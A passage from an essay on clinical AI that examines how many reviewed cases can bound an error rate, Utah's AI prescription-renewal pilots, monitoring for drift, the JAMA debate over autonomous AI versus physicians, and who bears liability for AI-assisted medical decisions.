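| 0 | 1.2% | 0.24% |
| 1 | 1.9% | 0.38% |
| 2 | 2.5% | 0.50% |
| 5 | 4.2% | 0.84% |

Testing whether a system's error rate is below the break-even point of 4.8% takes fairly few cases, since 63 without an error are enough. Testing for rare, severe errors takes far more.

These limits hold only if the checkers notice every error. If they notice only 40%, the limit becomes 3/(0.4 × *n*), so the error rate could still be 3% when they find no errors in 250 cases. The limits also depend on later patients resembling those in the test, which may not be true if the first people to try a service are younger or healthier than those who follow.

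### The first autonomous retinopathy device

In 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, the first AI system that makes a diagnosis without a clinician interpreting the image. It examines photographs of the retina for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the eye's blood vessels that can cause blindness, and its result indicates whether a primary care clinic should refer the patient to an eye specialist.

Michael Abràmoff and colleagues published the trial behind the authorisation in the same year. They enrolled 900 people with diabetes in primary care clinics and set minimum targets in advance, 85% for sensitivity and 82.5% for specificity. A specialist reading centre provided the reference standard, using wider photographs and another type of scan that the system didn't have. The system's sensitivity was 87.2% (95% interval 81.8% to 91.2%) and its specificity was 90.7% (88.3% to 92.7%). It could give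 a result for 96.1% of patients, and the rest would need another kind of examination.

The whole interval for specificity lies above the bar, but the interval for sensitivity starts below it, so the trial doesn't rule out a true sensitivity of 82% or 83%. Only about 200 of the participants had the disease. With the same observed sensitivity, the researchers would have needed roughly 900 to put the whole interval above 85%.

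A system's accuracy should be compared with the care that patients would actually get. A sensitivity of 87% would be poor if every patient would otherwise see a specialist who misses almost nothing. But if a specialist would find 95% of cases and only half of the patients keep the appointment, specialists would find 47 or 48 of every 100 cases, while a system in a clinic that patients already visit would find 87. Retinopathy also usually develops slowly, so a repeat test a year later can often find a missed case in time. A system that looked for a detached retina would need a higher sensitivity.

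### Utah's prescription renewals

Utah, by contrast, has physicians check a set number of cases after an AI service that renews prescriptions has opened to patients. In January 2026 the state waived some of its rules for Doctronic, a health technology company. Patients choose from about 190 medicines, answer questions and pay $4, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026). The list excludes pain management drugs, ADHD drugs and injectables, as Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* reports. The FDA has signalled that it doesn't plan to intervene, according to Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026).

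According to Nonalgorithmic, Doctronic's physicians have to check 250 requests for each group of medicines before the pharmacy receives them, and another 1,000 afterwards. The system then works alone and refers a case to a clinician only when its own rules require it. Stanford's Freeman Spogli Institute's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* instead describes the first stage as covering 250 patients. The difference matters because 250 requests spread over 190 medicines would be little more than one for each.

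Even if physicians found no errors in 250 cases in each group, the error rate in a group could still be as high as 1.2%, or 3% if they noticed only 40% of errors. The next 1,000 reviews would narrow this range considerably, but any errors they revealed would already have reached patients. Doctronic also told regulators that its AI had matched clinicians in 99.2% of 500 urgent care cases, according to Becker's Hospital Review. This is weak evidence about renewals, because treating a new complaint is a different task from noticing that an old prescription no longer suits the patient.

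TechTarget reports that in the first five months, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and referred the other 28% to a physician. Reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and considered 69% of the referrals appropriate. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* points out that the sample was small and that the reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians.

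We can't tell from the 91% how often the AI was wrong. If the physicians were right in every disagreement, the AI was wrong in 9% of the renewals it recommended. For the reviewer in the example above, that is well over the break-even of 4.8%, so review should continue. But if the physicians and the AI were each wrong in 5% of cases, and their errors were unrelated, they would also agree about 90% of the time. *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides that the State of Utah prepared for its medical licensing board, reports that reviewers agreed with the AI as often as with each other, which fits this second possibility.

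Agreement can also hide errors that the AI and the physician share. Some medicines on the list, including levothyroxine for thyroid disease and sacubitril-valsartan for heart failure, require blood tests. Researchers writing in *JAMA Internal Medicine*, quoted by Nonalgorithmic, found nothing in the public materials showing that the system has access to a patient's laboratory results or physician's notes. They warn, "Rules cannot escalate on data the system does not see." If the reviewing physician can't see a worrying blood test either, both will approve the renewal, and it will count as a success in the pilot's statistics.

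When the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy considered whether to require access to patients' health records, its *Policy Memorandum* (2026) weighed the advantages of access against the information clinicians usually have when they renew prescriptions. That is the right comparison, as it was for retinopathy, because a clinician who renews a prescription without opening the record wouldn't see the blood test either. But Alan Smith, who chairs the licensing board, told the Associated Press that when he sees patients after six months, he often finds that their medical history or situation has changed. A slower renewal that includes a visit can catch such changes.

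The Utah Investigative Journalism Project obtained later figures, which Nonalgorithmic summarises. Patients made 2,317 requests from January to September, and the AI completed fewer than 600. In 13 of the reviewed renewals, both reviewing physicians disagreed with the AI and there were safety concerns. That is a rate of at least 2.2% if all 13 were among the renewals the AI completed, or 0.6% if they came from all the requests. Doctronic claims 97% agreement with physicians and no adverse events. Even if every adverse event came to light, finding none in fewer than 600 completed renewals would still be consistent with a rate of about one in 200. With so few requests, at most nine groups of medicines could have reached 250 requests each.

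The licensing board called for the pilot's suspension in April. According to KUER's *Utah dismisses medical board call to halt its pioneering AI prescription program* (2026), the state refused, saying the pilot was safe because a physician was reviewing every decision. That reason applies only to the first phase, since the later phases remove that review. After about three months, the state said it had received no reports of serious safety incidents. Doctronic had given it analyses of the cases in which the AI and the supervising clinicians disagreed, and these put the risk at minor to moderate at most. The state also said it didn't yet have robust evidence of benefits, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*.

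Doctronic must report to the state every month, and the *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) calls for separate rates of agreement on renewals and refusals. Separate rates are useful because a wrong renewal can leave a patient on a harmful drug, while a wrong refusal can leave a patient without a necessary one. Besides setting the number of cases to review, regulators need to decide how many errors, and of what severity, would keep a system from moving to the next phase.

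Utah's newer pilots vary the amount of checking. Nolla Health's AI began prescribing eight acne creams and gels in October 2026. A physician reviews prescriptions for the first 100 patients in advance and the next 400 in weekly batches afterwards, then checks at least 10% each month, according to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026). Even if the first 100 cases contain no errors, the true error rate could still be 3%. That may be tolerable when the likely harm is dry or red skin, but it would be much harder to justify for heart medicines. August AI, which will renew prescriptions for long-term conditions, needs written approval from regulators before it reduces human oversight. Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026) describes a similar move from reviewing in advance to reviewing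 afterwards. FOX 13's *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators* reports that the state is also setting up a network of outside evaluators. This would reduce the reliance on companies' own physicians.

### Monitoring after launch

A system that passes its first test can become less accurate when its patients change, a clinic buys new equipment, or the developer updates the software. This is called drift. If a system's error rate rises from 3% to 6%, it is now above the 4.8% break-even point, and a hospital that was right to stop reviewing its outputs should start reviewing them again.

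Spot checks detect a large rise in the error rate much sooner than a small one. Suppose a service handles 1,000 patients a month and a physician checks a random 10%. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 2% to 4%, she needs to check about 390 cases, which takes about four months. For a rise from 2% to 3%, she needs about 1,400 cases, which takes 14 months. An error that affects one patient in 1,000 would appear in her sample about once every ten months.

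Checking finished decisions also doesn't show whether the hospital has chosen the right arrangement. If clinicians always work with the system, nobody observes what either would have decided alone. Khosravi and Huo propose random replays with only the person or only the system, which would show this. Rerunning the system on a radiology case takes almost no effort, but a clinician who hasn't seen the output has to read the scan again.

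The method starts with a small pilot in which every case is decided in all three ways. From these cases, a statistical model learns to predict how the person alone or the system alone would score on others. For each later case, the estimated gain from working together is

score together − predicted score alone − correction

The correction is zero unless the hospital replays the case. If it does, the correction is the difference between the actual and predicted scores alone, divided by the chance of replay.

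Suppose the joint decision is right, which scores 1, and the model predicts a score of 0.8 for the radiologist alone. Without a replay, the estimated gain is 0.2. If the hospital replays one case in five and the radiologist is wrong, the estimate for this case is 0.2 + 0.8/0.2, or 4.2. If she is right, it is 0.2 − 0.2/0.2, or −0.8. The average of these estimates over many cases is correct, although the individual figures look absurd. Poor predictions only make the average noisier.

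Khosravi and Huo also work out which cases to replay. Within each comparison, the best chance of replay is proportional to the square root of the ratio of the expected squared error in predicting the missing result to the cost of replay. A type of case with four times the expected squared error should therefore have twice the chance of replay, and one that costs four times as much should have half the chance. The method also spends more of the budget on whichever comparison is harder to settle, the one with the person or the one with the system. The hospital keeps the joint arrangement only if the lower confidence limits for both gains are above zero, or above a minimum gain it has chosen.

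In simulations where one comparison was much harder than the other, this method correctly found that the joint arrangement beat both alternatives 77% of the time, compared with 65% for a standard sampling method with the same budget. When the two comparisons were equally hard, it found this only 39% of the time, compared with 44% for the standard method. A hospital that applied the rule mechanically could therefore often abandon an arrangement that was better than both alternatives. If an arrangement fails the test, the hospital should run more replays unless the results clearly favour the person or the system alone.

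The method's accuracy on real cases is also limited. Khosravi and Huo tested it on data from a chest X-ray study, after shifting the average results to make the comparisons close. With a fifth of the possible replays, its typical error was about a third smaller than the standard method's, but still about as large as the gain being measured. The data came from experiments with stored cases, so nobody yet knows how well the method would work in a clinic.

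Replay produces a second decision, but the hospital still needs a reference standard to tell which decision was right. In breast screening, getting one can take two years. A clinician who replays a case from the record also can't examine the patient as she was on the day, so the comparison may underestimate how well a person alone would have done. And because the method estimates an average over a set of cases, a hospital would have to repeat it regularly to detect drift.

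In the last phase of Utah's pilot, the system would decide most renewals alone. The state could adapt the method by having independent physicians decide a random sample of requests without seeing the AI's recommendations. Other physicians would review the AI's recommendations on another sample. If the state also followed up on the patients, it could tell whether the AI was still accurate enough to work alone. The state's slides list checks for drift among its ideas for long-term regulation.

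## Who should hold the final decision and answer for it

In the last phase of Utah's pilot, a wrong renewal could harm a patient whose request no physician had seen. Someone would still have to explain the mistake to her, pay for her care and decide whether the service should continue. Error rates can help a state decide when to stop reviewing a system's outputs, but they don't determine who should answer for the remaining errors.

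### Deciding, overruling and answering

People arguing about the "final decision" often confuse three roles. The first is making the decision, such as choosing the diagnosis or the dose. The second is having the authority to overrule it. The third is being answerable for it, which means explaining it afterwards and, if it was wrong, facing consequences such as a lawsuit or the loss of a licence.

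In an ordinary clinic the doctor makes the decision, has final authority over it and answers for it, although a competent adult can refuse whatever she recommends. AI can separate these roles. A radiologist with 72 seconds per report can overrule the system and answers for every report, but in most of them the system has in effect made the decision. UpDoc, which the FDA cleared in 2025, tells adults with type 2 diabetes how much insulin to take. Hindustan Times' *AI is neither poison nor panacea for doctors* explains that clinicians set the targets and limits, and that the system can withhold advice or tell a patient to seek help. The system chooses each dose, while the clinician uses her authority in advance by setting the limits. This leaves open who should answer for a harmful dose within those limits.

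### The argument in *JAMA*

In August 2026 *JAMA* published an essay, *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, by Ezekiel Emanuel, a bioethicist at the University of Pennsylvania, Abe Baker-Butler, a research fellow there, and Neal and Vinod Khosla. Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) gives a detailed account of it. The argument has three premises:

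1. AI systems will do better than physicians at five cognitive tasks: gathering information from patients, diagnosing, choosing tests, recommending treatment and managing chronic disease.
2. Once they do, keeping physicians in control of these tasks will make care worse.
3. Whoever does the tasks best should do them.

The first two are factual claims. They don't show that anyone should hand over a decision unless the reader also accepts the third, which is a judgement about what matters in medical care. The essay predicts that AI will be ready to work alone in "some, maybe many" clinical workflows by 2030.

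Two of the authors could profit if that happens. Neal Khosla runs Curai Health, which treats patients online with AI and keeps a medical team for prescriptions and complicated cases, according to TecnoAndroid's *IA autonoma in medicina*. His father Vinod has invested in Curai and in OpenAI. Anjana Sharma, in *Insights from Anjana Sharma, MD, MAS, on healthcare, AI, ethics*, suggests this may be the strongest possible conflict of interest. Emanuel had for years dismissed Vinod Khosla's predictions about AI replacing doctors' work, and brought Khosla in when he decided to test them.

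A financial stake is a reason to check how the authors chose the studies they cite, though it doesn't make those studies wrong. epocrates' *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (2026) reports that they dismissed a meta-analysis of 83 studies that found no clear advantage for AI, because 80 of the studies used older versions of ChatGPT. That is a fair reason to dismiss it when forecasting how newer models will perform. However, their second premise relies on a meta-analysis of 106 experiments by Vaccaro and colleagues, which has the same weakness because it includes nothing after June 2023.

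### Whether AI will do the five tasks better

The authors acknowledge that the evidence for the first premise comes mostly from simulated consultations and written cases. They also cite a few recent studies in which physicians did as well as AI or better, for example on patients with atypical features. The cardiologist Eric Topol wrote on X that the claim "remains unproven" in real-world medicine, according to Southwick (2026), in *Ezekiel Emanuel*.

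Robert Wachter, who heads the department of medicine at the University of California, San Francisco, answered the essay in a post called "On Straw Men and Doormen". He accepts that AI will often beat doctors when someone supplies "a curated set of facts". But patients usually don't know which facts matter, and he cites the study by Bean and colleagues, in which members of the public got poor results from language models that do well on exams.

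Emanuel and Baker-Butler wrote a reply without the Khoslas, and Wachter (2026) published it in *Straw Men and Doormen, Revisited*. They object that Bean's participants were describing someone else's illness. A participant might read that the patient had the worst headache of his life and tell the model only that it was a "bad headache", whereas a person in that pain would say how bad it was. They also cite a study in which physicians rated AMIE favourably at drawing out patients' complaints in 97% of consultations, compared with 50% for doctors.

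Their criticism of Bean's study is fair, but a real patient can also leave out a symptom she doesn't connect with her illness. AMIE's patients were actors too, so that study can't settle the point either.

Their better evidence is a study by Zeltzer of 461 real visits. An AI system questioned each patient in an online chat and recommended treatment, then a physician with access to its recommendations saw the patient. The AI's recommendations were better than the physicians'. This is strong evidence against the idea that AI needs a doctor to collect the facts, at least for patients like these. It is weaker evidence that physicians made good advice worse, because they may not have read the AI's recommendations.

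Wachter expects AI eventually to make sense of messy real cases too, so he and the authors disagree about diagnosis mainly on timing. Another physician, Sumant Ranji, raises a more lasting objection in *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD, on "Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians"*. He points out that hospitals have spent decades improving measurable steps in care, and patients have not always done better. His example is the trial at Penda's clinics, where notes improved but treatment failures did not clearly fall. That trial tested AI as an adviser and was too small to rule out a useful benefit, so it doesn't refute the premise. It does show that a better diagnosis may not make a patient healthier.

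### Whether physicians' control makes care worse

For the second premise, the authors cite Vaccaro and colleagues' finding that people tended to make decisions worse when the system performed better than they did. They add a 2025 review of 52 clinical studies, which found that physicians with AI "neither outperformed medical AI alone" nor beat whichever of the two did better alone. This second result is weaker than the premise requires, because a team that fails to beat the system may still match it, and the physicians in it may do something else that the patient values.

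The essay gives two reasons why physicians might do harm. People often reject advice from algorithms even after learning that it is more accurate, a tendency that appears in about 75% of studies on the subject and is strongest among experts. Physicians may also lose skill as they rely on AI, though the essay's evidence for this, from colonoscopy, is disputed. The essay also compares medicine with chess, where a computer beat the world champion in 1997 and, by 2017, programs alone were better than the best teams of people and programs. The comparison is limited because a chess player and a program both see the whole board, while a doctor may know something about the patient that the system doesn't.

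Emanuel told Southwick that if AI is right 99.9% of the time, doctors who correct it can introduce errors, and that this becomes more likely as AI improves. The arithmetic supports him, since a reviewer who corrects 40% of such a system's errors improves the results only if she spoils fewer than about one in 2,500 of its correct outputs. But none of the diagnostic results he and his co-authors cite is close to 99.9%. In one, OpenAI's o3 ranked the right diagnosis first in 60% of 377 complex cases. At that accuracy, a reviewer who corrected 40% of the errors could spoil up to 27% of the correct answers before the results got worse overall. It is doubtful that physicians could correct 40%, since those in the comparison got only 16% of a subset of the cases right by themselves.

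The authors make an exception for radiology, where they think AI alone has not reliably outperformed physicians and the two work best together. That view fits the Swedish and German screening programmes, though neither tested AI alone. By making the exception, the authors also concede that the second premise has to be established for each task.

They also claim more than their evidence supports when they say that people "in (or on) the loop" are likely to make AI's performance worse. The experiments they rely on mainly concern people who worked through cases with a system. Those experiments provide little evidence about monitoring, audits or limits on an insulin dose, where nobody replaces the system's individual answers with their own.

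### Whether accuracy should settle who decides

Wachter's main objection, which he calls the doorman fallacy, is that doctors do other work as well. TecnoAndroid explains that people expected automatic doors to put doormen out of work, but doormen also took in parcels, listened to residents' complaints and fed their pets, and luxury buildings still employ them. Doctors likewise tell patients that they are dying, and guide them towards a choice they can accept.

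Emanuel and Baker-Butler reply that keeping a doorman doesn't kill anyone. They cite an estimate that US doctors make about 12 million wrong diagnoses a year, and compare physician oversight to letting people drive when a self-driving car would be safer. But doctors make those mistakes now, and might avoid many of them if they used a good system. Judging oversight requires knowing how many mistakes doctors would add to those the system makes alone, and nobody has counted these in routine care.

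Both sides have a point because they are talking about different roles. A doctor can explain a prognosis without having the authority to change a diagnosis, just as a doorman can take in parcels without controlling the door. Wachter's doorman analogy is therefore a reason for hospitals to keep doctors, but it doesn't by itself justify giving them a veto.

The American Medical Association (AMA) defends a wider role for physicians. In August 2026 it published a framework with the Digital Medicine Society, which Owens (2026) describes in *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI*. According to the framework, individual tasks will change but physicians' responsibilities will not. These include human connection, clinical judgement, the responsible use of technology, "balancing competing risks" and decisions that reflect each patient's preferences and goals. John Whyte, the AMA's chief executive,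 doubts that performing a diagnostic test amounts to practising medicine. The AMA represents physicians, so it too has an interest in the outcome.

If Whyte is right, a hospital could let AI make diagnoses and still leave the practice of medicine to doctors. The framework would then conflict less with the first premise than it seems to. It conflicts with the third premise because it treats the five tasks as parts of a larger job whose purpose the patient helps to set.

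Andrew Parsons of the University of Virginia and Adam Rodman of Harvard, who co-authored the o1 study, argue this view more fully in *Annals of Internal Medicine*. UVA Research News' *The Crucial Responsibilities Doctors Must Never Offshore to AI* (2026) quotes them at length. They accept that AI can match or exceed doctors at some diagnostic tasks. But they argue that choosing a treatment means choosing which risks a particular patient should take, and that patients often differ from the people in the trials behind the guidelines. They write that "deviating from the technically correct answer is often good medicine ..."

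Suppose guidelines recommend a blood thinner for an 82-year-old woman because it lowers her risk of stroke. She lives alone, has fallen three times this year and fears a bleed more than a stroke. Not prescribing the drug could be the right decision for her, but a system that scored each decision against the guideline would count it as an error.

A defender of the *JAMA* essay can reply that AI could also ask this woman what she fears. The bioethicist John Lantos writes that when he was seriously ill, his doctors gave him excellent treatment, but chatbots were better at helping him understand what was going on. He is only one patient, and was unusually able to question a chatbot, but his experience shows that AI can help with more than diagnosis.

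Parsons and Rodman base their case on accountability. They argue that a clinician who will have to answer for the result "weighs options differently than a system with nothing to lose". That is plausible, but weighing options differently doesn't always lead to better decisions. A doctor who fears a lawsuit may order tests the patient doesn't need. In the chest X-ray experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, paying radiologists for accuracy did not significantly change how they used the system's predictions, though a small bonus is not much like having to face a patient's family.

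In their view, a clinician also owns a decision only if they still reason about it and have a stake in its outcome. Many current arrangements would fail this condition. For example, a radiologist who approves a report with a click has a stake in the outcome but hasn't reasoned about the decision.

An emergency physician who recently joined an AI company argues in the Los Angeles Times' *AI could democratize medicine, but better regulation comes first* (2026) that cost and doctor shortages leave many Americans choosing "between AI and nothing". Rajiva Gupta, who wrote the Hindustan Times article, wants India to avoid AI-only care for people who can't afford a doctor. If the AI is worse than a doctor, he worries that poor patients will get worse care. If it is better, they would get more accurate care than people who pay for a doctor, but would have nobody to turn to when it goes wrong.

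Evidence could resolve some of these disagreements, but not all of them.

| Disagreement | What could settle it |
|---|---|
| Can AI take a history from real patients as well as a doctor can? | Trials with patients who describe their own illness |
| Do doctors who overrule a better system add more errors than they remove? | Counts of right and wrong overrides for each task |
| Do clinicians decide better because they will have to answer for the result? | Comparisons of similar cases under different liability rules |
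| Should a patient be able to choose a less accurate human decision? | A judgement about her freedom and what others should pay for |
| Is she owed a person who answers for the decision, even if that person doesn't improve it? | A judgement about what care is for |

The *JAMA* paper's conclusion is compatible with the last point. A hospital could let a system decide alone and still name a person who has to explain the decision to the patient and put things right. That person would be answerable for choosing and monitoring the system, which someone can do properly even if they may not be able to reason through every case.

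### Liability when a clinician follows or overrides AI

So far, the law has mostly treated the clinician as the person who made the decision. In the United States, a patient who sues over a missed diagnosis usually has to show that the clinician fell below the standard of care, roughly what a competent colleague would have done, and that this caused the harm. Following the system's advice is not a complete defence, and overruling it is not automatically negligent. The patient may also sue the hospital, either as the clinician's employer or for failing to choose and maintain the software properly. A claim against the developer is usually harder, partly because the developer can argue that a trained professional stood between its product and the patient.

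In an interview for Health Populi's *Dr. Wachter Bets on A Giant Leap for AI in Health Care* (2026), Wachter recalled a question from Michelle Mello, a health-law scholar at Stanford. She asked whether it is fair to make physicians responsible for catching an error by a system that was right the last 20 times and that they have learned to trust, when they are the ones patients will sue. Twenty right answers in a row prove little, because a system that is wrong in one case in 20 will produce such a run 36% of the time. But few people would keep checking as carefully after such a run as they did before.

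Kevin Tobia, Aileen Nielsen and Alexander Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, asked US adults to judge a physician who accepted or rejected an AI system's treatment advice and whose patient then came to harm. Participants judged physicians less harshly for accepting advice to give standard care than for rejecting it. When the system advised unusual care, rejecting the advice and giving standard care did not similarly protect physicians from blame.

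In *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists* (2025), Michael Bernstein and colleagues asked people to act as jurors in hypothetical cases where a radiologist had missed a brain bleed or a lung cancer. Participants were more likely to side with the patient if an AI system had found the abnormality than if the system had missed it too. They tended to be more forgiving of the radiologist if they also learned how often the system raised false alarms. Participants read short written accounts, without expert witnesses or discussion among jurors, so the results show a tendency and can't predict a verdict.

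If radiologists expect jurors to think this way, they have a reason to agree with every positive result. In the screening example, a radiologist who recalled all 872 women with positive scans would never have to explain to a court why she had dismissed a true warning, but she would no longer protect the 792 healthy women from a needless biopsy. The hospital would be paying for a review that left all of the system's positive results unchanged.

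### The moral crumple zone

Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist who studies automation, coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had little control over it. Blaming that person protects the technology's reputation, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) discusses the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island and the crash of Air France flight 447. In both, public accounts concentrated on the operators' mistakes, although the design of the control room or cockpit had made those mistakes more likely.

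The radiologist with 72 seconds per report is in this position. Her signature makes her answerable for errors she had no time to find, while the people who set her workload may never have to explain it. Green raised the same worry about officials who sign off on government algorithms. The AMA insists that physicians remain responsible, which could make the problem worse if hospitals accept that responsibility on physicians' behalf without giving them the time to exercise it.

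Taking away the radiologist's authority to overrule the system would not help her if she still had to answer for the result. Whoever controls the decision has to be accountable for it, and there are several ways to arrange that.

The developer could be liable for errors a system makes when a hospital uses it as intended. Michael Abràmoff, who developed the retinopathy system IDx-DR, has argued that the makers of autonomous AI should accept this responsibility. A developer can see the same error in many hospitals, correct it for all of them at once and include the expected cost of errors in its price. An EU directive adopted in 2024 makes claims against developers easier by treating software, including AI, as a product. But a developer doesn't control whether a hospital installs a new scanner or uses the system on children. Making developers pay for every error could also keep a system off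 the market even if it would do less harm than doctors. Emanuel told Southwick that people forgive "death by human" a little more easily than death by machine.

Hospitals control staffing, equipment and the choice of system, so they are the natural defendant when the person overseeing the system had no time to check it. But the patient would still have to find out whether the developer, the hospital or the clinician was at fault, which can take years and cost more than many claims are worth.

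Insurance can pay an injured patient without first settling who was at fault. New Zealand compensates people for many injuries from medical treatment without requiring them to prove fault. With AI, the premium is hard to set. Suppose a harmful prescription renewal costs the insurer $50,000 on average. If one renewal in 10,000 is harmful, the insurer needs $5 per renewal, more than the $4 Doctronic charges. If one in 200 is harmful, which Doctronic's results so far don't rule out, the insurer needs $250. The insurer would therefore want the same evidence as a regulator, and would charge more to a developer that couldn't supply it. Charging every developer the same premium would give them little reason to improve their systems.

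Emanuel and Wachter agree on one reform, a licensing system for autonomous clinical AI similar to the one for doctors. They propose it with Alon Bergman, according to Axios' *Future of Health Care*. Owens reports that the FDA has also issued a discussion paper on assessing generative AI devices much as physicians are evaluated. A regulator could suspend a licence after serious errors to protect later patients. Suspension would not compensate the patient who was harmed, so a licence would have to come with insurance or a company that can be sued.

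### A disagreement the clinician can't explain

Suppose a system has proved more accurate than a hospital's doctors at deciding which patients with a fever need intravenous antibiotics. It advises against them for an elderly man. His doctor has examined him and thinks he looks seriously ill, but she can't name any finding that the system lacks.

The *JAMA* paper implies that the doctor should not control this decision, because doctors who overrule a better system do more harm than good on average. Wachter could answer that a patient's appearance may be the kind of information the system never receives. Parsons and Rodman offer her only limited support, because their examples of good deviations involve a patient's goals and circumstances, which a doctor can usually put into words, while this disagreement is about whether the man is ill. The AMA's framework leaves the judgement with her but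 doesn't make it more likely to be right.

The decision should depend on how often doctors are right in this kind of disagreement, not on the system's overall accuracy. Suppose the hospital has records of 100 earlier patients for whom the system advised against antibiotics and a doctor felt uneasy without being able to explain why. Blood tests later showed that eight of them had a serious infection. If leaving such an infection untreated does 20 times as much harm as giving needless antibiotics, following the system does 160 units of harm (8 × 20), while following the doctors does 92, one for each patient treated needlessly. The hospital should therefore let its doctors treat such patients, even though the doctors are usually wrong. If only two of the 100 had been infected, following the system would do 40 units of harm and following the doctors 98, so the hospital should ask its doctors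 to withhold antibiotics.

Most hospitals have no such records, because doctors don't write down their hunches. Hospitals could start by asking doctors to log each unexplained disagreement before the test results arrive. Meehl would have treated a claimed exception the same way, as a prediction that someone can score.

Until then, the rule should depend on how much harm each kind of mistake would do. A few doses of antibiotics usually do limited harm, while a serious infection can kill within hours, so the doctor should be able to start treatment on her own authority and stop it if the tests are clear. If she wanted to operate against the system's advice, an unexplained feeling should be enough to get a second opinion from a surgeon who has seen neither her view nor the system's, but not enough to justify the operation. In either case, she should tell the patient that she and the system disagree.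 He can't judge which of them is right, but he can decide how much risk to accept and whether to refuse treatment.

She could be sued whichever way she decides. If she follows the system and the man dies, his family can point out that she thought he was seriously ill. If she treats him and the drug damages his kidneys, they can point to the system's advice. A hospital that wants her to use her judgement honestly should therefore answer for decisions that follow its rule. The hospital chose the system and holds the records of past disagreements, while she had one patient and perhaps an hour to decide.
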